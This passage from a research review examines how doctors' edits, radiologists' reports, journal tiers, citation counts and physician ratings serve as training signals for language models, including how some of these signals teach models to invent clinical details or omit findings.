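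To decide which edits are fit for training, Jeong and colleagues split the changes in each note into atomic edits, the smallest changes made for a single reason. They classify each atomic edit in three ways. A clinical edit changes medical content, for example from "antibiotics" to "vancomycin", whereas a non-clinical edit changes only format or style. A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports it and ungrounded otherwise. An ungrounded edit may be true, but the model could not have derived it from its input. An edit is global if most clinicians would make it and personal if it reflects local or individual taste, such as a liking for bullet points.

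### Training on simulated edits

Real edits to patients' notes are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. For up to 5,821 admissions, three small open models used the patient's earlier notes to draft the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for that patient, first in content and then in style. No doctor edited these drafts, but every added detail came from a real clinician's summary. The edits were heavy, lengthening the drafts by one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, from an average of 107 words to 305. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and found all of them reasonable.

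GPT-5.5 also tagged the edits. It received the draft, the edited version and the patient's earlier notes, listed the atomic edits and classified each one. The researchers could then undo any class of edit by removing inserted text, restoring deleted text and changing replaced wording back to the original. They made one filtered training set by undoing the ungrounded edits, and a stricter one by undoing the personal edits as well.

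Each model then underwent supervised fine-tuning on the edited versions of its own drafts. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B. "Match" measures how much the medical terms overlap with those in clinicians' summaries, "support" is the share of statements that the earlier notes back up, and "accuracy" is a score from 1 to 5.

| Training target | Match | Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
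| No training | 0.253 | 0.900 | 3.39 |
| Raw edits | 0.380 | 0.753 | 1.94 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits undone | 0.382 | 0.783 | 2.21 |
| 50% undone | 0.372 | 0.811 | 2.40 |
| 75% undone | 0.376 | 0.828 | 2.72 |
| All undone | 0.371 | 0.880 | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits made the summaries much more like the clinicians' and much less accurate. Accuracy also fell from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma-3-4B, which had started low. Undoing the ungrounded edits restored most of Qwen's accuracy and barely reduced its match with the clinicians' summaries. This was partly because the researchers had removed unsupported statements from the clinicians' summaries before measuring the match, so a model could gain little by imitating unsupported additions.

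Filtering out the last quarter of the ungrounded edits accounts for more than two-fifths of the recovery in accuracy, so a filter that misses some of them loses much of that recovery. The tagger does miss some, and it agreed with clinicians about grounding on 80 percent of edits to Qwen's drafts. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as tagger and filter, accuracy recovered only to 2.85.

Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten admissions with the untrained models' drafts, judging only how well the earlier notes supported them. After training on raw edits, the summary was better supported than the untrained draft in two cases and worse in eight. After training with ungrounded edits undone, it was better in three, equal in six and worse in one. With the stricter filter, it was better in five, equal in one and worse in four. Ten admissions are too few to rank the filters. The stricter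 filter also relies on a doubtful distinction between global and personal edits. The tagger and the experts agreed on which kind an edit was in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts were unanimous in only 16.

The study's main weakness is that GPT-5.5 made the edits, and a busy doctor might add far less. But fine-tuning on the clinicians' original summaries also reduced factual support, for all three models and on all three measures, so the simulated edits are not the only cause. MIMIC-III does not contain every document the clinicians could see, so some of the content that appeared ungrounded may have had support at the hospital. The models were not given those documents either, however, so training on that content would still teach them to invent details.

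### Whether preference pairs share the fault

Jeong and colleagues used the edited notes only as training targets, not in preference pairs. In a pair, a fact that the doctor added would appear only in the chosen text, so it would not cancel out like an overlooked error, which appears in both texts.

In the potassium example, suppose the drafts never contain a potassium level and doctors add one to 40 percent of them. Whenever the two texts in a pair differ on this point, the chosen text is the one with the level. In the other 60 percent of pairs, neither text has a level, so those pairs provide no evidence against including one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pairs therefore keeps raising the probability that a note with a potassium level is better, toward certainty. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to include a level in only 40 percent of notes. In principle, DPO on raw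 edits could make a model fabricate facts more often than doctors add them. Undoing the ungrounded edits would also prevent this, because the two texts would no longer differ on this point.

The closest experimental evidence concerns what doctors leave out. A radiologist asked by the intensive-care unit to check a tube's position may not mention that the patient's heart is slightly enlarged. That can be sensible in context, but a model trained on the report learns that such a heart needs no comment. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had two radiologists re-read X-rays from a public dataset. The original reports had left out an enlarged heart in 14 of the 32 cases where at least one radiologist judged it definitely or probably present, partial lung collapse in 21 of 55, and fluid around the lungs in 16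 of 142. Counting a finding when either radiologist saw it probably overstates these rates somewhat.

Kobayashi and colleagues made preference pairs by editing a model's own report into two versions, one that mentioned a finding and one that didn't. They labelled the version that agreed with the radiologist's report as chosen, so every finding a radiologist omitted produced a pair with its labels reversed. They then took X-rays whose findings were known and deleted the finding from 10, 20 or 30 percent of the positive reports. With each increase, the model trained with plain DPO detected fewer of the findings that were present. A model trained with a variant of DPO designed to tolerate mislabelled pairs also detected few at the higher rates. The variant gives less weight to pairs with unusually high loss, which the reversed pairs did not necessarily have.

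Omissions matter even when most reports are complete. Suppose radiologists mention 70 percent of enlarged hearts, chosen at random. If an image has a probability p of showing an enlarged heart, its report mentions one with probability 0.7p. A model that mentions the finding only when this probability exceeds 0.5 therefore needs p to be above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. It reports the obvious cases but omits many of the uncertain ones.

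The remedy that Kobayashi and colleagues propose is to treat a finding that the report omits as unknown, instead of absent. Let m be the probability that the model prefers the version with the finding, and let α be the share of all images in which the finding is truly present. Write E₊ for an average over those images, E₋ for an average over images without the finding, and E for an average over all images. The loss they would like to minimise is

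α · E₊[−log m] + (1 − α) · E₋[−log(1 − m)].

The second term is out of reach, because nobody knows which of the images without a mention are truly clear. But the average over all images combines both groups:

E[−log(1 − m)] = α · E₊[−log(1 − m)] + (1 − α) · E₋[−log(1 − m)].

Solving this for the unknown term and substituting it gives

loss = α · E₊[−log m] − α · E₊[−log(1 − m)] + E[−log(1 − m)].

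A developer can compute every term from the positive reports, the whole dataset and an estimate of α, provided that the findings radiologists mention are typical of those they omit. When 30 percent of the mentions were deleted at random and α was correct, the corrected model still detected 76 to 77 percent of findings. On real reports, the correction recovered more omitted findings than plain DPO overall, though the test set of 500 images was too small for certainty. It did not help with enlarged hearts, because those that radiologists had mentioned differed systematically from those they had omitted, which a statistical test confirmed and which violates the assumption.

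### Invented references to earlier scans

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with the patient's previous one, and their reports contain sentences such as "the opacity has increased". A model trained to write reports from the new image alone learns to make such comparisons with X-rays it was never given. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues found that their model did this in about half its reports (*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, 2024).

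To suppress the habit, the researchers had GPT-4 remove references to earlier scans from 19,806 radiologists' reports that were likely to contain them. GPT-4 changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" and deleted lines such as "Cardiac size is unchanged", which have no definite meaning without the earlier scan. The cleaned report was the chosen text and the radiologist's original was the rejected one. Because most lines were identical in both, the researchers also tried versions of DPO that gave those lines half weight or none.

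| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | Reports with at least one | Reports with a major error (33 checked by experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | 52% | 64% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on cleaned reports | 1.28 | 56% | 61% |
| Standard DPO | 0.42 | 27% | 64% |
| DPO, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 21% | 85% |
| DPO, unchanged lines ignored | 0.39 | 25% | 70% |

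DPO cut the invented references by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while supervised fine-tuning barely changed their number. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data is not enough and the DPO loss is necessary. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because GPT-4 had removed only about 60 percent of the references. By their keyword count, the cleaned reports still contained 23,169 lines that mentioned earlier scans, about 1.2 per report. The fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 per report, so it matched its training reports fairly closely. DPO was less affected by the incomplete cleaning because many of the remaining references were in both the original and the cleaned reports, so they largely cancelled in the loss. More thorough cleaning might have made fine-tuning work as well, as undoing ungrounded edits did for discharge summaries.

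Reducing the references did not make the rest of the report more accurate. The version that removed the most references also had the most reports with major errors, 28 out of 33, compared with 21 for the original model. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning scored best on an automated measure of clinical quality.

These pairs mark the radiologist's original report as worse, although the radiologist had seen the earlier scan and compared the two correctly. If the labels were reversed, the same pairs would make the model more likely to invent comparisons. DPO suppressed the fault because someone had identified it and built pairs to penalize it. In raw records of doctors' edits, the doctor's text is labeled as the preferred one.

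### DPO and fine-tuning on other clinical tasks

DPO has done well in general comparisons on medical tasks, but few of those comparisons can show whether a model has learned to fabricate. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning alone with fine-tuning followed by DPO on two small open models. Adding DPO raised accuracy on open-ended medical exam questions from 28 to 36 percent for Llama 3 and from 33 to 40 percent for Mistral. It also helped with deciding whether a doctor or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message. DPO added nothing on a simple task with a written rule, recognising descriptions of urinary tract infections, where fine-tuning alone was almost perfect.

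Private information played little part in these tasks. An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, and the rejected answer was one that the exam's writers had marked as wrong. One doctor had sorted the patients' messages by written criteria, and the study left out ambiguous messages. The models also learned to summarise discharge notes, and the average grade for their summaries rose from 4.21 to 4.34 out of 5 for Llama and from 3.98 to 4.08 for Mistral. But GPT-4 gave the grades and had also written the chosen summaries, while an older Llama model had written the rejected ones, so the gain may partly reflect that the models came to write more like GPT-4.

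Even when the chosen texts are well grounded, a model trained with DPO may still invent facts. In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite informal nursing notes in a professional style. Their training pairs ranked expert-checked GPT versions above the untrained model's versions and the nurses' originals. Experts rated the untrained model's accuracy at 65.2 out of 100 and the trained model's at 79.6, but the study had no fine-tuned model for comparison. In a sample printed to illustrate the improvement, the nurse recorded that staff had lowered a patient's oxygen to 50 percent. The trained model wrote that they had lowered it from 60 percent to 50, and it added earlier values for two other ventilator settings. None of these earlier values appear in the nurse's note or the expert-checked version.

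The choice of rejected text matters too. *RRG-DPO* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the radiologist's report as the chosen text and another patient's report as the rejected one. It scored models from 0 to 1 by how well the findings in their reports agreed with the radiologists'. Picking the rejected report at random lowered the score from 0.380 to 0.359, perhaps because such a report is too easy to tell apart from the right one. Picking at random from the 20 most similar reports raised the score to 0.407, and picking the one of those 20 whose findings conflicted most raised it to 0.420. Adding terms to the loss that protect the accurate parts of both texts raised it further, to 0.443.

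These scores treat the radiologists' reports as correct, so they would not penalize a model that learned to omit the findings radiologists omit. Having an expert review the outputs is a better check. In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025), a radiologist compared reports on 100 X-rays and preferred the DPO-trained model's in 33 cases and the original model's in 7, with 60 ties. This supports using DPO, but it is one person's judgement of overall quality and does not count invented facts.

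### Drafts that are good enough

Doctors also leave many drafts unchanged, and a developer may take this as approval. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts directly for others, and told the model what to change for the rest. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly.

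Some of the untouched drafts contained advice the surgeon would not have given. One told patients they could wash their hair a week after the operation. The surgeon would have said two weeks but left the sentence alone because it was "not completely wrong". The log records this draft as accepted, so supervised fine-tuning on it would train the model on its own advice as though a surgeon had chosen it.

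The time editing takes helps to explain this. An edited answer took 50 seconds on average, about as long as one written from scratch. The average over all drafts was 28 seconds, which implies about 21 seconds for a draft that the surgeon left alone. Correcting a minor flaw therefore more than doubled the time spent on a question. A correction may also be partial. One draft wrongly answered no to a question about whether surgeons put a needle in the eye. One surgeon rewrote the sentence to say that some steps do use needles, while another had the model delete it. Both edits remove the false statement, but only the first teaches the correct answer.

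A doctor's acceptance of a draft is still some evidence of its quality. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated the lightly edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the answers written from scratch.

Doctors change far more in notes about their own patients than the eye surgeons did when answering general questions for a study. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), Cho, Guo and colleagues classed 175 clinicians as moderate editors, who left 5.5 percent of sections unchanged, and 28 as heavy editors, who left 1.7 percent unchanged. The eye surgeons left 76 percent of drafts unchanged, so unchanged text should not be interpreted the same way in both settings.

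The likelihood that an unedited draft is sound also depends on the doctor. Suppose 80 percent of drafts are sound, and doctors never change a sound one. If a careful doctor corrects 90 percent of the flawed drafts, then 0.80/(0.80 + 0.02), or about 98 percent, of the drafts she leaves alone are sound. If a hurried doctor corrects only 30 percent, the figure is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.14), or about 85 percent, only slightly above the 80 percent before review. The number of edits alone doesn't show whether a doctor is careful, because one who makes few edits may have received better drafts. Planting known errors, as researchers did with translators, would measure how many each doctor catches, but it would be unsafe in real patients' records.

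## Journal editors' choices and citation counts as training signals

Editors who accept a manuscript and scientists who cite one paper and not another leave behind only their choices, whereas translators and doctors leave corrected text. Together, these observed decisions record what a field thought of its own research. Two groups used such records to teach language models which research is worth doing. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on the standing of the journal that published a paper. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on a paper's citation count.

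### Predicting the journal's tier

Gong and colleagues sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited). For management, the researchers ranked 19 journals themselves. For the other seven fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against citation metrics and the journal lists that tenure committees use. The team gave each article its journal's tier. A language model then condensed the article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that included the research question and its theoretical framing but left out the results, the journal and the authors.

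The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to read a pitch and produce one of the four labels. They had 4,479 training examples for management and between 2,094 and 5,593 for each of the other fields. The test articles were all published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The researchers also gave the 120 management test pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members, 174 junior researchers, and 11 leading general-purpose models of March 2026.

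| Who assigned the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote (103 pitches without a tie) | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote (89 pitches without a tie) | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 59.2% |

In the other fields, the best fine-tuned model scored between 55.0 percent (public administration) and 85.5 percent (psychology). Before fine-tuning, the same models scored close to chance.

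General-purpose models did very poorly on this test, but much better when they had to pick which of two management pitches came from the higher tier. GPT-4.1 got 76.0 percent of 300 pairs right without any fine-tuning, and three newer models got between 74.0 and 78.7 percent. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 to 84.3 percent. So the models could already put pitches in roughly the right order, and their main weakness was not knowing where one tier ends and the next begins. Six of the 11 never used the lowest label, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the articles in a single tier. Much of the large gain on the four-tier test probably came from learning how to use the labels.

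The experts had similar trouble with the labels. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The experts' kappa was 0.047. If they used the four tiers equally often, two experts would have chosen the same tier for a pitch about 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement but gives credit for near misses, was 0.307. Gong and colleagues conclude that the experts roughly agreed on which pitches were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. The experts did not judge the side-by-side pairs, so we don't know whether they would have matched the model's 84.3 percent.

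The fine-tuned models may also have used clues that have little to do with an idea's merit. A model must learn which tier a clue goes with before it can use it, and fine-tuning teaches that connection. This weakens Gong and colleagues' argument against the possibility, which is that untrained models would also have exploited such clues and scored above chance. Topic, for example, gives some information about the label, since *Strategic Management Journal* is in the top tier and *Journal of Organizational Behavior Management* is in the bottom one. In psychology, where accuracy was highest, the list included journals that mainly publish literature reviews, and a model can recognise a review without judging its merit. The researchers also ran checks without those journals, however.

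Peer review may have left traces in the pitches. A model wrote them from published articles, which the authors had revised to satisfy a journal's reviewers, and it was told to preserve the authors' terminology and theoretical sophistication. If top journals push authors toward grander framing, the text partly reflects the label that models are asked to predict from it. When the researchers cut the pitches to between 40 and 60 words, the small GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent, so it evidently relied on wording or detail that the cut removed. The larger GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent.

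### Predicting citations

Tong and colleagues began with 2.1 million papers from arXiv, an open repository where researchers post their work, often before a journal accepts it. They paired papers from the same subcategory and a similar date, and marked the more cited one as preferred. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30 percent of the higher count. A pair with 30 and 22 citations, for example, was excluded because 8 is less than 30 percent of 30. This produced 720,341 preference pairs, 83 percent of them from physics.

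They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, to train a judge on these pairs. The judge is a language model that reads two titles and abstracts with their dates, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. For each pair, the model writes eight answers, and each gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes answers with positive values more probable and answers with negative values less probable. A pair that the model gets right or wrong all eight times has no such effect. DPO on the same pairs would have trained a model to write the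 more cited abstract, whereas the judge only reads the abstracts.

The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter judge. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
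| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 81.6 percent on the first test. The gain on review scores is impressive for a model trained only on citations, but Tong and colleagues made that comparison easy. They used submissions to ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), which publishes its reviews. They dropped the submissions whose reviewers were least confident or disagreed most, then kept only the top and bottom tenth by average score. The two papers in a pair typically differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The model can tell the best-received papers from the worst-received, but editors have the most difficulty with the ones in between.

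Citations also depend on who wrote a paper and how fashionable its subject is. The researchers controlled for the author with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subcategory. They controlled for the subject with another 245 pairs whose abstracts were close in meaning, as measured by a separate model. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so author fame and broad topic can't explain the whole effect. But neither control matches papers by place of publication. A paper at a leading conference may attract citations because more people see it, and a judge could learn what such papers look like.

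Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads a recent paper and proposes eight follow-up studies, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every proposal with every other, and a proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. When three general-purpose models were asked which proposal would collect more citations, they picked the trained 30B generator's over the original model's for 81.5 percent of test papers. But a generator trained with an ordinary model as its judge, without citation training, also won 73.0 percent, so learning from citations added only 8.5 points. Nobody carried out any of the proposed studies, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge, so the results show that language models predicted more citations for the new proposals but not that the proposals are better research.

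### What it takes to beat the experts

The fine-tuned models beat a panel of management experts at predicting which tier of journal had published an article. Publication was itself an expert decision, made by editors and reviewers from the same profession as the panel.

Individual reviewers are poor predictors of such a record because they agree so little with one another. A meta-analysis of 48 studies, cited by Gong and colleagues, found an average kappa of 0.17 among journal reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent some of its submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 25.9 percent of them the first time and 23.0 percent the second, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). If each committee accepts 26 percent of papers and they disagree on 23 percent, a second committee would reject about 44 percent of the papers the first one accepted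 (11.5/26). A model fitted to thousands of such decisions can predict the next one better than a single reviewer does, since random errors tend to cancel.

It doesn't follow that the model is a better judge of quality. Suppose that the record ranks the better paper higher in 70 percent of pairs. An expert who always recognised the better paper would agree with the record only 70 percent of the time and would lose to a model that agreed with it 84 percent of the time. More generally, if a judge agrees with the record in a share m of pairs, and the record is right in a share r, then the judge is right in a share that lies between

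|m + r − 1| and 1 − |m − r|.

If r is 0.70, the model with m = 0.84 is right on 54 to 86 percent of pairs, and an expert with m = 0.70 is right on 40 to 100 percent. The model is right on 86 percent if it disagrees with the record only where the record is wrong, and on 54 percent if it repeats all the record's mistakes and disagrees only where the record is right.

Anyone who concludes that the model has better judgement must therefore assume that the record's errors are mostly random. Shared errors would push the model toward the bottom of its range. The best-known evidence of shared error is Peters and Ceci's 1982 experiment, described in *Publishing Without Journals* (2026). They took twelve published psychology articles, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented low-status ones, and resubmitted them to the journals that had printed them. Editors or reviewers recognised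 three. The journals reviewed the other nine and rejected eight, mostly citing serious flaws in method. The rejections suggest prejudice against unknown institutions, but the experiment had no comparison group resubmitted under the original affiliations. A journal that rejects most manuscripts might, by chance alone, reject many articles it had already published.

Another assumption is that the experts and the model were answering the same question. The experts were asked to rate the quality of an idea, but the researchers marked their answers by journal tier, which the model had practised predicting thousands of times. Tier also depends on the results, the data and the writing, which the original editors had seen but which were missing from the pitches given to the panel and the model. Gong and colleagues note that a strong idea may end up in a lower journal because of poor execution, so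 an expert who recognises the idea's strength can be marked wrong.

The expert vote also used only about three ratings per pitch. When the researchers drew panels of that size from the junior group, the majority vote was right 36.1 percent of the time, compared with 40.8 percent for the full junior group, which had about 21 ratings per pitch. A larger expert panel would probably have scored above 41.6 percent too.

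Finally, the argument holds only if there is a single standard of quality for the record to approximate. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) ranked five ways of reviewing papers with language models against reviewers' scores, citations and acceptance decisions. Each measure gave a different ranking, and no method came first on all three. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked researchers in quantum algorithms to compare proposed projects and found that some had opposite preferences on the same pairs. One researcher may value novelty where another wants broad application, and a model trained on everyone's choices would learn an average that might match neither researcher's preferences.

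Gong and colleagues concede much of this. They call journal tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, "not a measure of objective merit", and warn that their models may inherit a preference for incremental research and dominant paradigms. They propose using the models to sort submissions, with people reviewing the uncertain cases. For the 10 percent of pitches on which the models were most confident, accuracy averaged 94.6 percent across the eight fields. But this is confidence about how the field would usually decide, so it does not protect against mistakes the field usually makes.

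### Rejected papers

Every pitch in the journal data, even in the lowest tier, came from an article that some journal had accepted, so the models never saw the manuscripts that editors spend most of their time rejecting. The data also don't show where each article was submitted before it was accepted. An article in a "fair" journal may have been rejected by two "exceptional" ones, or its authors may never have tried them. This missing information resembles the selective labels problem in bail decisions.

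ICLR publishes rejected submissions as well as accepted ones, which helps fill this gap. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned models on about 25,000 ICLR submissions, half accepted and half rejected, after removing authors' names and other giveaways. Their best model, which reads images of the pages, predicted 68.3 percent of decisions correctly, versus 65.6 percent for the best general-purpose model. They estimate from the NeurIPS experiments that even an ideal predictor would reach only about 80 percent on a balanced set, because chance accounts for the rest.

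The model did well on papers that reviewers had rated very high or very low, but was near chance on those in between. At the conference's real acceptance rate, only 47 percent of the model's acceptances matched the conference's decisions, compared with 82 percent of its rejections. This problem would hardly arise in a dataset of only published articles. Even this dataset is incomplete, because Konan and colleagues left out withdrawn submissions, and authors often withdraw after bad reviews.

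### Drifting standards

A record of past decisions also goes out of date. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It got 46.7 percent right, compared with 58.3 percent for the same architecture trained on recent articles, and it predicted "exceptional" about 50 percent too often. The researchers attribute this to top journals becoming harder to get into as submissions have grown, so that a pitch they would once have accepted no longer gets in. The model trained on older articles also had fewer examples (3,368), which may account for part of its lower accuracy.

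The machine-learning conferences changed faster. Konan and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply between 2025 and 2026 for every kind of model they tested, and that models trained only on decisions up to 2025 performed poorly on those from 2026. They expect that such models will need retraining as new decisions arrive.

Comparing papers from the same period avoids part of the problem, because a standard that rises for all papers rises equally for both papers in a pair. It doesn't correct for a change in a field's interests, because that change affects which paper in a pair wins. The citation judge was right on 83.4 percent of pairs from January to July 2025 and on 81.4 percent of pairs from September to December, but those few months are too short to test the effect of such a change.

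### Prestige and presentation

If reviewers favour polished papers or famous universities, a model trained on their decisions might do the same. The evidence on presentation is fairly direct. Konan and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to countable features of ICLR papers, such as length and the number of references to figures. It predicted 61.1 percent of decisions correctly, so these features alone account for more than half of the full model's improvement over chance. When the researchers shrank ten pages into one image, the share of text that the underlying model could read fell from about 80 to about 30 percent, but accuracy fell only from 68.3 to 66.1 percent.

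Appearance probably contributes to these predictions, though the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the text that remained legible. This is not clearly an error, because authors who did more experiments have more to report and more figures to show. But a developer who used such a model to reward an automated researcher would also be rewarding length and polish even when they did not reflect more work.

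The evidence on prestige bias is indirect, because it comes from two audits of language models used as reviewers rather than models trained on editorial decisions. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that the reviewing models mark down papers from lower-ranked institutions, though they occasionally over-correct in those papers' favour. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found a penalty in the same direction as the one known from human review, but no people reviewed the same manuscripts, so the study can't show whether the model's bias is larger or smaller than theirs. The journal and conference models never saw authors' names, which rules out the most obvious way for them to learn this bias. They could still learn it from subjects or writing styles associated with elite departments, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

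### Training on later impact

Some researchers have tried to avoid reviewers' errors by training on what happened to papers after review. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a model to write reviews and ratings like human reviewers'. They then trained it further with GRPO on accepted papers, using citations in place of reviewers' opinions. A paper's target rating was its citation count divided by 5, capped at 10, and the reward fell as the model's rating moved away from the target. High ratings for papers with more than 150 citations earned a bonus.

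The test set was 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. The table shows how closely each set of ratings matched the papers' ranking by citations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no match.

| Ratings from | The 1,000 most cited | 218 papers first public after June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.492 | 0.392 |
| Model trained to imitate reviewers | 0.681 | 0.601 |
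| The same model after citation training | 0.776 | 0.651 |

Before any training on citation counts, the model trained to imitate reviewers already predicted citations much better than the reviewers did. Imitation may have cancelled out the reviewers' random errors, or the model may have remembered well-known papers from text in its original training data. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gives a reason to suspect memory. Across six systems, models classified 58 percent of the ideas that reviewers had graded most novel as already studied, compared with 28 percent of those graded least novel, possibly because they remembered the papers. The 218 later papers are a better test because they appeared after the release of the model that Rasool and colleagues started from. On those papers, imitating reviewers still produced most of the improvement, and citation training added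 only 0.05.

A selection effect also makes the comparison unfair to the reviewers. The test set contains only rejected papers, so it leaves out most papers with very high ratings, which would usually have been accepted. The remaining ratings cluster around 5 out of 10, so there is little variation to compare with citations. Even simple statistical baselines reached 0.53 on the 1,000 most cited papers, more than the reviewers did. The test set also omits papers that never found a publisher.

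Reviewers had given a rating of 7 or more to 1.4 percent of the 211 rejected papers that later collected at least 29 citations. The citation-trained model did so for 9.5 percent, so it would still have missed most of them. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that training and testing on citations is circular, and that citations reflect venue, reputation and fashion as well as merit. They did not compare the rejected manuscripts with the published versions, so they cannot rule out that some rejections were right at the time and prompted the revisions that made the papers worth citing.

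Training on the wording of citations raises the same problem. *EchoReview* (2026) trains a reviewer model on what later papers said when they cited earlier ones, and warns that the model could amplify existing biases and narrow the range of scientific perspectives.

Authors may know something about their papers that neither reviewers nor these models can learn from the manuscript. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared reviewers' scores with authors' own rankings of their submissions and found that the authors' rankings predicted citations better. An author knows which results were robust and which barely worked, and the published record doesn't include that information.

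## Physicians who disagree about which answer is better

Work records, such as doctors' edits to notes, usually contain one expert's decision per case, so researchers who want to measure disagreement have to give the same case to several experts. Several groups have done this by asking physicians to judge AI-written answers to health questions. These are judgements made for a study, not observed decisions from ordinary work. But every physician reads the same text, so none of them has private information about the patient, and their disagreement must have other causes.

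### How often physicians agree

The largest collection of such judgements is in HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians read a conversation and a model's response, then mark whether the response meets a criterion, such as asking for information it needs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases.

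Much of the agreement on the other 77.5 percent could be due to chance. Physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met, so two who did so at random would agree 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65 percent of the time. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance used earlier for journal editors, is therefore only about 0.37. OpenAI reported lower agreement between physicians, at 55 to 75 percent, probably because its measure gives the rarer "not met" judgements as much weight as the common "met" ones. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as an automatic grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

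Four newer datasets range from fairly factual tasks to openly contested ones. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), two physicians independently looked for the faulty step in each of 1,000 chains of medical reasoning. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had ten physicians judge whether five models had answered 200 questions correctly. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues asked 25 physicians to choose between two defensible recommendations in each of 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists use eight five-point scales to rate 360 answers to invented messages from people in distress.

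| Task | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Finding the faulty step (*MedPRMBench*) | κ = 0.69 |
| Judging whether a clinical answer is correct (German questions) | κ = 0.61 |
| Judging whether a response meets a criterion (HealthBench) | κ ≈ 0.37 |
| Choosing between defensible recommendations (Chandak and colleagues) | κ = 0.24 |
| Rating answers about mental health (Jafari and colleagues) | ICC = 0.09 to 0.30 |

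The last row uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters.

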